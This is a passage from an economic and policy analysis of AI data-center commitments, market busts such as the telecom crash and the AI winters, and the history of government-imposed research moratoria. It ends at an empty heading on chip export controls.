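**Purchases.** Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each publish a total for goods they have agreed to buy, but Sean points out that they count in different ways. Alphabet's $924.4 billion includes open purchase orders and counts the maximum for long-term contracts in which the price or volume can vary. Meta's $454.5 billion covers only non-cancelable contracts and counts the minimum for variable ones. Amazon's $159.6 billion covers property and equipment, also counts the minimum, and leaves out routine orders that Amazon can generally cancel. Microsoft's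 latest quarterly filing gives no total. Because the methods differ, Alphabet's total being almost six times Amazon's does not mean that Alphabet is six times as committed.

The payment dates are more useful than the totals. Alphabet owes $213.4 billion within twelve months, slightly more than the top of its capex plan for 2026, although some of what it owes is not for capex. Amazon owes only $63.9 billion in 2027 and about $25 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is less than a third of the $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026, so Amazon could cut its capex deeply in 2027 and still honor every contract in its total.

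At the end of March 2026, Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) listed $47.65 billion of non-cancelable payments due in 2027. Six months later, the amount due in 2027 was $121.4 billion. About 60% of what Meta must now pay in 2027 was therefore not yet committed in March, and a slowdown that began then could have prevented it. Much of the spending that forecasters expect in 2029 is presumably also uncommitted today, so a slowdown that began now could prevent it.

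A data-center lease begins when the landlord hands over a finished building with working power and cooling, and the tenant pays nothing until then. The five hyperscalers have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun, according to Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026). Microsoft's will begin at various dates up to fiscal 2034, and Meta's up to 2036. In March, the total was a little over $700 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026).

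The $1.3 trillion is the undiscounted total of rent due over terms of up to 30 years. If the average lease ran for 15 years, the rent would come to about $87 billion a year, little more than a tenth of the five companies' capex in 2026. The leases also cover buildings but not the chips inside them, so a company could honor all of its leases and still add little compute.

Some data center leases are easier to leave than they appear, but the tenant may have to pay to do so. Meta is building a data center in Louisiana called Hyperion, which belongs mostly to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. 金融界 reports that Meta will rent it for four years from 2029, with an option to extend to 20. Meta's published commitment of $12.3 billion covers only the first four years. But if Meta leaves before the 20 years are up, it must cover any losses to the bondholders, who lent about $27 billion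 for construction. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and has not recorded it as a liability.

**Announced plans.** IREN has secured more than 5 gigawatts of power and has another 35 gigawatts "in development". Its co-chief executive said that many of the later projects are at an early stage, that some will never get a grid connection, and that the company can set its own pace. A forecast that treated all 40 gigawatts as committed would overstate IREN's committed power by a factor of up to eight.

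### Lead times and shortages

Companies commit years ahead because they cannot get what they need at short notice. Constructing a data center takes longer than installing the chips. IREN needed about 14 months to go from groundworks to a working cluster at one site, and it cites a worldwide average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt building alone. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 to turn delivered hardware into a service that earned revenue, and only weeks by the end of that year.

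Memory and power equipment are harder to get. Buyers have reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, so a company deciding today to expand faster would struggle to find any. Equipment makers' order books suggest similar waits for generators and turbines. Caterpillar has a record backlog of $78 billion and increased its power-generation sales by 75% in a year, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. An analyst quoted in Okaz says orders already guarantee much of the sector's expected revenue growth through 2027.

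Grid connections are the least predictable of these inputs. BTW Media notes that a signed lease does not supply a building with power, and lists late grid connections, late deliveries of turbines and transformers, and legal challenges to permits among the risks in Meta's leases. Some hyperscalers now help their suppliers get a place in the queue for equipment. By June, Alphabet had guaranteed up to $7.6 billion so that energy companies could order power equipment with long lead times on its behalf.

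Long lead times give the committed-trajectory argument some support, because much of the capacity that will open in 2027 comes from decisions companies made in 2025 and 2026. Changing plans now would mainly affect 2028 and later. The earlier finding that at least half of the 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta takes effect in 2027 or later also supports the argument.

Shortages make the total commitments harder to interpret, because they push companies to sign longer agreements than they otherwise would. Microsoft warns investors that it may be able to obtain scarce supplies only by making long-term purchase commitments. Alphabet's agreements to reserve factory capacity run through 2032. A company may sign such an agreement to secure deliveries in 2027 without being confident that it will need the equipment in 2032. If the shortage ends, the company will have a strong reason to renegotiate.

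Expensive memory can also inflate these totals, as it does capex, without adding any compute.

### Ways out of a commitment

Hyperscalers already have some ways to reduce their commitments. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the obligation shrinks if the provider can sell that capacity to someone else. Oracle decided against part of an expansion at the campus it runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. In March 2026, Particle News reported that Microsoft and Meta were in talks to take the space.

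In the Abilene case, one company's retreat might not reduce the world's compute at all. Exits of this kind work as long as another buyer is waiting, and in late 2026 there were plenty. Amazon's cloud business said it had sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). In a general slump, everyone would look for a buyer at once. Murugaboopathy, who wrote the Reuters report on leases, warns that companies could then be left paying for costly capacity that is "difficult to shed". That would hurt those companies badly, but it supports the committed-trajectory argument, because the buildings would exist and somebody could use them cheaply.

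Guarantees have a similar effect. Alphabet has promised to cover $48.0 billion of rent that other companies owe on data centers, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If one of these tenants defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the data center, so a weak neocloud's failure would change who runs it without removing the capacity.

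Prepayments make a commitment even firmer. One IREN customer signed a five-year contract and prepaid about 90% of the cost of the chips, so it has little to gain by backing out.

Orders may also overstate demand, because some may be duplicates. A builder that fears a long wait might reserve turbines from two manufacturers and keep whichever arrives first. Two developers competing for the same tenant might each order equipment for a data center. Both orders would enter a backlog, but only one would lead to a working data center. The totals companies publish don't show how common duplicates are. They are more likely among cancelable orders and early-stage projects than among Meta's non-cancelable contracts or Alphabet's half-built sites, so they weaken the argument most for the years after 2027.

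Companies can honor their contracts only if they have the money. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. Most other forecasts of their spending are well above $1.8 trillion, and higher spending would widen the gap unless revenue also rose. The four can probably borrow or sell shares to fill it, since they are among the most creditworthy companies in the world. Neoclouds already pay far more for their debt, and a lender can stop a half-built project by refusing the next loan. If a buyer goes bankrupt, the supplier may recover only part of what the contract was worth.

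A law can affect even the firmest commitments. An executive quoted in Okaz expects projects already under way to continue if governments restrict new sites. That is plausible if the rules cover only new construction, but legislatures could also restrict existing data centers. A limit on the size of training runs would forbid the largest runs but let the chips be used for other work. An order to close data centers would idle the chips at once, and their owners might still owe rent and energy payments.

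Sanders's bill lies somewhere between these. If its ban on upgrades covered the replacement of worn-out chips, the affected stock would shrink as in the last column of the example, by 3% in the first year and by almost half within four years. Chips that companies had ordered but could no longer install in the US might go to data centers abroad. Brett Ryan, an economist at Deutsche Bank, told the Financial Times that companies will build these projects somewhere if there is demand for them.

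### Taking a larger share of existing compute

The leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's compute, so they could keep expanding for a while even if the total stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but that each company's frontier lab may use only about half of what the company owns. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, or serves Google's cloud customers. Both companies could reassign many of these chips to their labs without buying more.

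Developers can also rent compute from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month. Meta was considering a similar business, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told shareholders that the company could sell spare capacity if it found it had overbuilt. A slump that led weaker firms to give up their compute could therefore help a stronger rival grow faster.

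In the worked example, suppose the frontier developers hold 40% of the 193.75 units, or 77.5 units, when all purchases stop. If they raise their share to 80% over two years, they will hold 140 of the remaining 175 units. That is 81% more compute than they started with, even though the world's total has fallen by 10%.

In practice, developers would have to outbid everyone else. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Google and Meta make a lot of money from advertising systems that use these chips, so the last chips would be the most expensive to obtain. Developers can also double their share from 40% to 80% only once. In the third year of the example, even an 80% share would be only 120 units, less than they held the year before.

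The same limit applies if the build-out continues at a slower pace. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year from that point would require the industry to more than double its capex each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

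## How do market-driven slowdowns end?

A market-driven slowdown usually ends for customers well before it ends for builders, because a bust makes existing capacity cheap. The full slowdown can last a few years or much longer. Telecom companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and customers eventually found uses for it. The 1980s companies that sold expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, never recovered. AI boomed again only about two decades later, with a different technology.

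### How a bust unfolds

Suppose a neocloud borrows $100 million to build a data center. It needs $25 million a year from customers to pay its lenders $20 million and cover $5 million in running costs. If customers pay only $18 million, the neocloud can keep the site running but can't pay its lenders in full. Lenders then charge similar companies higher interest rates or stop lending to them, and some projects that would have made money at the old rate no longer do.

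Orders for new equipment fall much faster than the use of existing equipment. If a company with 100 units of capacity planned to add 50 this year but adds only 25, its capacity still grows by a quarter, while its suppliers sell it half as much as they expected.

If the neocloud defaults, its lenders will sell the data center for whatever they can get. A buyer who pays $20 million needs only about $4 million a year to cover the purchase, plus the same $5 million to run the site. The buyer can therefore charge customers $9 million a year, 64% less than the original owner had planned. At that price, customers can afford uses that were too expensive before, and they start to fill the empty capacity.

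The same low prices discourage new construction. Anyone who builds a new site still needs $25 million a year and can't compete with an owner who needs $9 million. Construction resumes only when demand has caught up with the old capacity, enough of that capacity has worn out, or building has become much cheaper. Use therefore recovers first, and orders to suppliers recover last and may take years longer.

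### The telecom bust after 2000

US companies increased their miles of long-distance fiber fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Many investors believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three months, a belief Odlyzko lists among the most destructive myths of the boom. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold in a year and about 65,000-fold in four years, so a fivefold increase in fiber would have seemed cautious.

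Share prices fell first. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that shares of US communications-equipment makers fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion. Shares of long-distance companies fell by 65%, a loss of $113 billion.

The companies that sold phone and data services did much better than their suppliers. Odlyzko finds that total service revenues were still rising, that wireless was booming, and that the decline at long-distance carriers was mostly in voice calls. The crash hit suppliers, as you would expect when their customers keep growing but expand their networks more slowly. Rising sales of AI services would therefore be weak evidence that makers of chips and servers were safe from a crash.

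Prices for network capacity fell even further than share prices. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001, according to the Utah newspaper Deseret News. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* reports that prices on most routes fell by more than 90% in two to three years, to a level at or below the sellers' costs. European prices seemed to have leveled off by April 2001, but after holding for a few more months they dropped by another 60% to 70%.

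Deseret News reported that 95% of fiber was idle. Carriers objected that the count should exclude dark fiber, strands with no equipment to send light through them. Their objection was reasonable because a company that has already dug a trench can add spare strands very cheaply, so the idle 95% of fiber accounted for less than 95% of the money spent. But working networks were nearly empty too. eWeek's *Bandwidth Blues* reported that executives who ran Internet backbones admitted to using a low single-digit percentage of their capacity. When WorldCom had to sell the network of Intermedia Communications, nobody wanted to buy it.

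Many newer companies had borrowed to lay their cables. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that by April 2002 many of them could not earn enough to pay the interest, and that the glut on routes such as United States to Europe looked likely to last five years or more. According to the Richmond Fed, the industry's own analysts did not know in early 2003 how long recovery would take. The Richmond Fed expected fewer suppliers to survive.

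Low prices can attract customers without making revenue recover. Level 3, which was building a large fiber network, planned to halve its prices every year. It expected demand to triple each time, which would have increased its revenue by 50% a year. If demand had only doubled, Level 3 would have carried twice as much traffic each year for the same revenue.

Owners of fiber networks took about a decade to recover. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged in 2003 as AboveNet. By 2011 it was earning $72 million on revenue of $472 million, and a year later the fiber company Zayo bought it for $2.2 billion. Global Crossing, which ran a worldwide network, was still losing money in 2009. The bust did benefit users. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* describes how surviving carriers put old strands into service for a fraction of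 the cost of digging new trenches. Netflix, Zoom and business cloud services later ran over that fiber.

### Why building does not restart at the old price

Builders often hold back even after a new project would cover its costs. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build now or later can wait to see whether prices fall, and the value of being able to wait is called option value. The firm loses this value once it builds, because it can't get its money back. A project must therefore be worth enough to cover both its construction cost and the lost option value.

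In their basic model, a firm should invest only when

*V* ≥ *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1)

where *V* is the value of the finished project, *I* is its cost, and *b* is a number greater than 1:

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *d*)/*s*² + √[((*r* − *d*)/*s*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*s*²]

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return investors could get elsewhere, and *s* is volatility, a measure of how much the project's value tends to move in a year. The payout rate, *d*, is what the owner of a finished project earns each year as a share of its value. A firm forgoes these earnings while it waits.

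When *r* and *d* are both 4%, the formula simplifies to *b* = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/*s*²). With volatility of 20%, *s*² is 0.04, the square root is 1.5 and *b* is 2. The factor *b*/(*b* − 1) is also 2, so a firm should build a $100 million data center only if it expects the finished project to be worth at least $200 million. With volatility of 40%, *b* falls to about 1.37 and the factor rises to about 3.7, so the project would have to be worth about $370 million, almost twice as much, even though the average outlook is the same.

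Dixit and Pindyck extend the model to firms that can also close. The table applies it to a data center that costs $100 million to build and $2 million a year to run, again with both rates at 4%. For simplicity, the site lasts forever and closing it is free, but reopening it costs the full $100 million again.

| Volatility of income | Firms build when yearly income reaches | Owners close when yearly income falls to |
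|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $2 million |
| 20% | about $12 million | about $1 million |
| 40% | about $20 million | about $0.7 million |

Without uncertainty, a builder needs $6 million a year in revenue, of which $4 million covers the construction cost and $2 million runs the site. With 20% volatility, it waits until revenue reaches about $12 million a year. An existing owner also waits, and will run the site at a loss for a while in the hope that prices recover. When annual revenue is between $1 million and $12 million, owners keep their sites open and nobody builds a new one.

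This gap produces hysteresis. Suppose income falls from $12 million to $1 million, the owner closes the site, and income then climbs back to $6 million. The cause of the closure is gone and a new site would cover its costs, but the owner still doesn't rebuild, because that would mean paying for construction and taking the same risk again.

A firm that has merely stopped expanding can get stuck in a similar way. A bust probably makes future income harder to predict. If volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, the firm will wait until income reaches about $20 million, so it won't resume building when income returns to the $12 million at which it last built. Its caution should fade as prices settle, and building could then restart without a further rise in income.

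Competition, by contrast, gives firms a reason to invest sooner. Suppose that an opportunity loses 16% of its value each year that a firm waits, because rivals take the customers. That loss adds to the cost of waiting and raises the payout rate from 4% to 20%. Even with volatility of 40%, the factor then drops from 3.7 to about 1.5. This may partly explain why AI companies have built so quickly in a very uncertain market. It also suggests that a slump could reinforce itself, since a company has less reason to hurry once its rivals have stopped building.

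Nobody knows the right volatility for an AI data center, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. The model also treats the whole cost as unrecoverable, which fits a bust better than a boom, when firms can resell their chips.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a long period when AI research attracts less funding and interest. Historians usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began around 1987.

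Governments caused the first slowdown by cutting research funding. A fall in sales could hardly have caused it, because AI researchers had almost nothing to sell. In 1966 a US committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal funding for it all but ended. In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh survey of the field in 1973, and the government ended support for AI at most universities. The same year, the US Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, from funding work with no direct military purpose. In 1974 DARPA canceled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year.

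The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the cuts did not amount to a winter. They hit a few elite laboratories, whose researchers later wrote the field's memoirs. Meanwhile, the AI interest group of the ACM, the main US society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Joining the group costs far less than running a laboratory, so these numbers don't show that research spending held up, but they do suggest that new people kept entering the field while its best-funded groups were losing funding.

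A government decision had started the slump in British AI research, which revived on a large scale only in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, when the government launched a £350 million computing program called Alvey. The program was a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to build computers that could reason and converse.

The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, for example to diagnose infections. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, used one to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and claimed that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that total investment reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

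Customers then found that expert systems needed specialist staff to maintain them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software that ran them. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that few other companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. The programs also could not learn, and they failed on cases just outside their rules. Cheaper software would not have helped much, because software was not the main expense.

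The hardware business collapsed even faster. By 1988, companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc. had sold perhaps 7,000 computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo sold to far more customers and soon did the same work for less. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. The software companies declined more slowly. Senator finds that a British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

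Historians disagree about how much the market caused the second AI winter. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes it to the crash in the market for expert systems, while Haigh describes the preceding boom as a government-funded bubble. DARPA had returned to AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, largely from fear of Japan, but at the end of 1987 it gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, and moved its money to high-performance computing. The market explanation fits the makers of Lisp machines, which lost their customers to better products and would probably have failed whatever DARPA did. University laboratories depended on DARPA, so its cuts probably hurt them more than the crash in expert systems did.

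According to Haigh, the slump that followed lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. But word counts exaggerate the decline, because many researchers continued their work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

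When investment returned after 2012, it went into neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s had ignored or dismissed. Expert systems never regained their earlier growth rate or level of investment. A long enough market slowdown can therefore end with investment returning to the field but not to the companies and methods that lost it.

### What survives a bust

Structures in the ground last longest. Most of the cost of a fiber network goes into digging trenches, getting permits and laying ducts, and nobody has to repeat that work when the owner goes bankrupt. TAT-14, a transatlantic cable, opened in March 2001, during the bust, and stayed in service until December 2020. Better equipment at the ends of a cable can also make old fiber carry more data, so technical progress often raised the value of the networks that bankrupt companies left behind.

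Know-how also survives, though other organizations are often the ones that use it. Companies later used techniques from the canceled Carnegie Mellon speech project in commercial products, and by 2001 the market for speech recognition had reached $4 billion. Rule-based processing, the core of expert systems, became an ordinary feature of Oracle's databases. Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded work on self-driving vehicles became an important foundation for later research.

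Specialized equipment, teams and suppliers decay much faster. A Lisp machine lost most of its appeal within a few years, even if it still worked. An expert system needed constant maintenance, so it became less useful soon after its owner broke up the team maintaining it. Suppliers that have closed factories or gone bankrupt can't fill a rush of orders, which can hold back a recovery even when customers have money again.

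### Chips are not fiber

The chips and servers in an AI data center usually cost more than the building around them, but chips last only about five years and newer ones soon undercut them. This makes AI's most expensive assets more like Lisp machines than like a fiber network, where the costly part remains usable after a bust. Someone who bought a bankrupt neocloud's site in 2028 would get a building and a grid connection that could last for decades, but would soon have to buy new chips.

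This should make a glut of AI compute shorter than a glut of fiber. The table compares the stock of chips from the previous section's worked example with a network that never wears out, assuming that demand is only half of capacity and that all purchases stop.

| Yearly growth in demand | Time to fill a network that never wears out | Time to fill a stock of five-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | about 4 years |
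| 20% | 3.8 years | about 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | about 1.5 years |

Chip lifetimes matter most when demand is weak. If demand grows by 50% a year, it fills the spare capacity of either a network or a stock of chips before much of it wears out. If demand is flat, the network stays half empty indefinitely, but enough chips wear out in about four years to bring capacity down to demand. This would take longer if owners kept old chips running.

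Buildings that outlive their chips would also make restarting easier. An owner with an empty but powered hall would have to pay only for chips and could install them in months. In Dixit and Pindyck's terms, the cost of re-entry would be lower, and the gap between the thresholds for closing and building would be narrower. This helps only if chip makers have kept their factories running, and they are as exposed as the telecom-equipment makers were in 2001.

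The drawback of short-lived chips is that an AI bust would leave behind much less of lasting value. Cheap fiber helped Internet companies for two decades, whereas cheap chips would help AI developers for perhaps three or four years, with the benefit shrinking every year.

AI in late 2026 also differs from telecom in 2001 in how much of the available capacity customers use. Backbone operators were using a few percent of their networks when prices collapsed, whereas AI compute is scarce and its rental price has been rising. For an AI glut to form, demand would have to fall or capacity would have to grow faster than demand. Today's scarcity is only limited reassurance, because builders place orders years before they know what demand will be.

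The owners are also financially stronger. Many of the telecom companies that failed had borrowed heavily and had little other business, and some neoclouds are in a similar position. The hyperscalers, however, can cover losses with income from cloud computing, advertising or retail. In a slump they could keep their data centers instead of selling them at a fifth of the cost, so compute prices might fall less than bandwidth prices did. New users would then save less, but builders' new sites could compete sooner.

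The expert-system bust is a better warning about demand than the telecom bust. Low prices revived telecom because high prices had kept people from using more bandwidth, but they couldn't revive expert systems because customers were short of skilled staff. Senator cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. If those pilots fail because the models are too expensive, cheap compute after a bust would help. If they fail because companies can't fit the models into their work, halving chip prices would do little, and recovery would depend on better products or more skilled users.

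Senator describes three ways for a boom to end: in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in realism, as the boom deflates slowly and people learn what the technology is good for; or in "explosion", when the technology fulfills its promises and transforms the world. He puts the Internet in the last group, despite its troubles after the 1990s. The investors who paid for its cables still lost fortunes, so AI could live up to its promise and also go through a bust that stops construction for years.

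## How long do government-imposed pauses last?

Governments have lifted some pauses within months and kept others for decades. How long a pause lasts depends partly on who can end it, because a president can withdraw an order in a day while a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it. It also depends on how many people want to do what the pause forbids. Many countries have banned human cloning for more than twenty years with little opposition, but the US government has changed its limits on AI chip exports several times in four years.

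A pause can also stop working while it is still law, because officials don't enforce it or companies find a way around it. One US rule on AI chips was law for 22 months, but officials never enforced it.

### Why restrictions tend to stay

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of governments to add restrictions more easily than they remove them. The simplest reason is that a repeal needs a new decision. In the US, the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to repeal a statute, so a pause written into law stays in force as long as any one of them still supports it. If each had an even chance of favoring repeal after the next election, and their views were independent, all three would favor it only one time in eight. Agreement is more likely than that because one party sometimes controls all three, but most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

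The coalition that won the restriction usually survives too, and it can gain members. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 essay exchange called the AI Pause Debate, argued that people with other motives, such as workers who feared for their jobs, might keep an AI pause going. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a precedent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. The German movement against nuclear power was decades older than the accident, and the moratorium gave it a chance to push for permanent closure.

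A restricted industry also loses the money and staff it would need to fight the restriction. Engineers retrain, suppliers close, and young people choose other careers. This would probably happen more slowly in AI than it did in nuclear power, because the hyperscalers have other large businesses and could keep paying lobbyists.

Regulators have their own reason to be strict, because the public blames them for accidents at plants they approved but rarely notices the plants they refused. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post reviewing the debate over pausing AI, gives US nuclear power as an example. The present regulator began work in 1975, and utilities have started very few new reactors since the late 1970s. The post also credits the regulator with preventing any major accident, but a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The post probably also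 blames the regulator too much for the lack of new reactors, since slow growth in electricity demand and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities.

Barnett saw two further reasons why an AI pause might become indefinite. If developers had to prove a system was safe before the pause could end, they might need decades, because nobody knows how to be sure that a system isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang would also grow as the pause went on, so a government might keep extending the pause for fear of a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

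Other participants doubted this. David Manheim, who favored a pause while governments set up a regulator, came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not accept that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. According to *Pause For Thought*, most participants expected any pause to be temporary, since computers would eventually become good enough to train an advanced model on a laptop. As a counterexample, the post cites California, which has largely stopped new housing without a police state, something people a century ago would have thought impossible.

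### Why restrictions give way

If one official can end a pause, the most obvious threat to it is a change of government. The White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025. An order issued at a random point in a presidential term comes, on average, two years before the next inauguration.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and married to the president of Anthropic, thought it would be bad to pause AI scaling through executive orders if the next party in power would probably overturn them, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving. Lifting such a pause might cause extraordinarily fast progress and a fiercer international race. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He had little confidence in either judgment.

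Lobbying would depend heavily on what the pause forbade. Suppose a government idles $500 billion of chips that last five years. Their owners lose about $100 billion of value a year, so they have a strong reason to fight the pause. After five years the chips would have worn out anyway, and pressure from their owners should be weaker. A ban on new data centers would instead protect existing ones from new competitors and might raise the price of renting chips, so some of the same owners could defend it.

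Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate, predicted that countries outside the pause would encourage AI investment to get ahead. As they caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would face growing pressure to lift the restriction quickly. Manheim replied to this kind of pessimism by pointing to arms-control treaties and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which achieved a good deal despite imperfect compliance. But a country that gave up those chemicals could buy substitutes, and there may be no substitute for the most capable AI.

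Evasion also tends to become easier with time. Belrose expected developers to rent hardware in countries without a pause, and to exploit the legal definition of a large model by building smaller models that used their parameters more efficiently. If AI chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $7 million in ten years, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Far more people could then afford to train such a model illegally. A pause that slowed chip development would slow this decline in cost.

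The ratchet argument implies that the yearly chance of repeal falls as a pause gets older, while Belrose's argument implies that it rises. The difference greatly affects how many pauses would still be in force later, as the table shows for pauses with a 20% chance of ending in their first year.

| Years since the start | Yearly chance of ending stays at 20% | Chance halves each year | Chance rises by 10 points each year |
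|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% | 56% |
| 3 | 51% | 68% | 34% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 7% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% | 0% |

If the chance of a pause ending halves each year, about 65% of the pauses never end. If it rises by 10 percentage points each year, none lasts ten years. After one year, the same share of pauses has ended in all three groups, so observers can learn almost nothing about how long a surviving pause will last from its first year.

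### What became of earlier moratoria

| Restriction | Start | End | Legal form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | Voluntary request by scientists | Federal guidelines from 1976 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | Executive funding pause | Government review of risky proposals |
| Nuclear tests by the US, UK and Soviet Union | November 1958 | September 1961 | Separate national pledges | Renewed tests, then a partial ban by treaty in 1963 |
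| US federal funding for human cloning | March 1997 | Still in place | Presidential directive | Statutory bans in many other countries |
| US trials of germline editing | December 2015 | Renewed each year | Condition in a yearly spending law | No permanent federal statute |
| Germany's oldest reactors | March 2011 | Summer 2011 | Three-month government order | Statute to close all reactors |

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months and was voluntary rather than government-imposed. Leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of this work with safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976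 and relaxed them over the following years as the early fears faded. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt on the riskier experiments. It extended the halt, then replaced it in February 1977 with an ordinance that allowed the work under extra safeguards.

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH lifted the pause 38 months later, once the health department had a process for reviewing dangerous proposals. A new president had taken office by then, but that probably did not cause the reversal, since the outgoing administration had already published guidance for the new process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous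 gain-of-function research.

In both areas of biology, officials lifted the pause once they had a review system to replace it. This gave worried people some protection and let scientists go back to work. A similar replacement may be harder to find for AI. Biologists broadly agreed on how to contain a microbe in a sealed laboratory, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether an advanced system is safe.

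*Pause For Thought* lists the ban on above-ground nuclear tests among Barnett's examples of temporary moratoria that became permanent, but the history supports him less than the list suggests. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all tests in November 1958 while they negotiated, but they had no treaty and no inspections. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the US followed two weeks later. The US carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

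The 1963 treaty was therefore a new agreement, made after the moratorium had failed. Unlike the moratorium, it permitted underground tests, so arms programs could continue and members had much less reason to leave, which probably helped it last. No member has ever withdrawn, though France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The limits on human cloning and germline editing (changes to embryos that future generations would inherit) are better evidence for the ratchet. In 1997, a few days after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. Congress never passed a general ban, but Britain and many other countries did. Since December 2015, a condition in yearly US spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use embryos with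 heritable genetic changes. The condition lapses unless Congress renews it, and in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee put it back.

The germline rule has lasted a decade, even though it is among the easiest kinds of law to end, since its opponents only have to keep it out of the next bill. It has survived because few people want to use the technology soon and many object to it on moral grounds. AI is in nearly the opposite position, with hundreds of millions of users and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. But many voters dislike AI, and a profitable industry can still lose a political fight if it is unpopular enough.

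Famous moratoria are a poor sample for predicting the next one. People remember them because the science was dramatic, the outcome was striking, or the ban is still in force. People rarely discuss moratoria that collapsed within weeks or covered something nobody wanted to do. Debaters also choose the cases that suit them. A fair estimate would start from a list of every moratorium that governments announced in some period and follow each one to its end. Without such a list, the six moratoria in the table show possible outcomes but not how common each one is.

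### US export controls on AI chips

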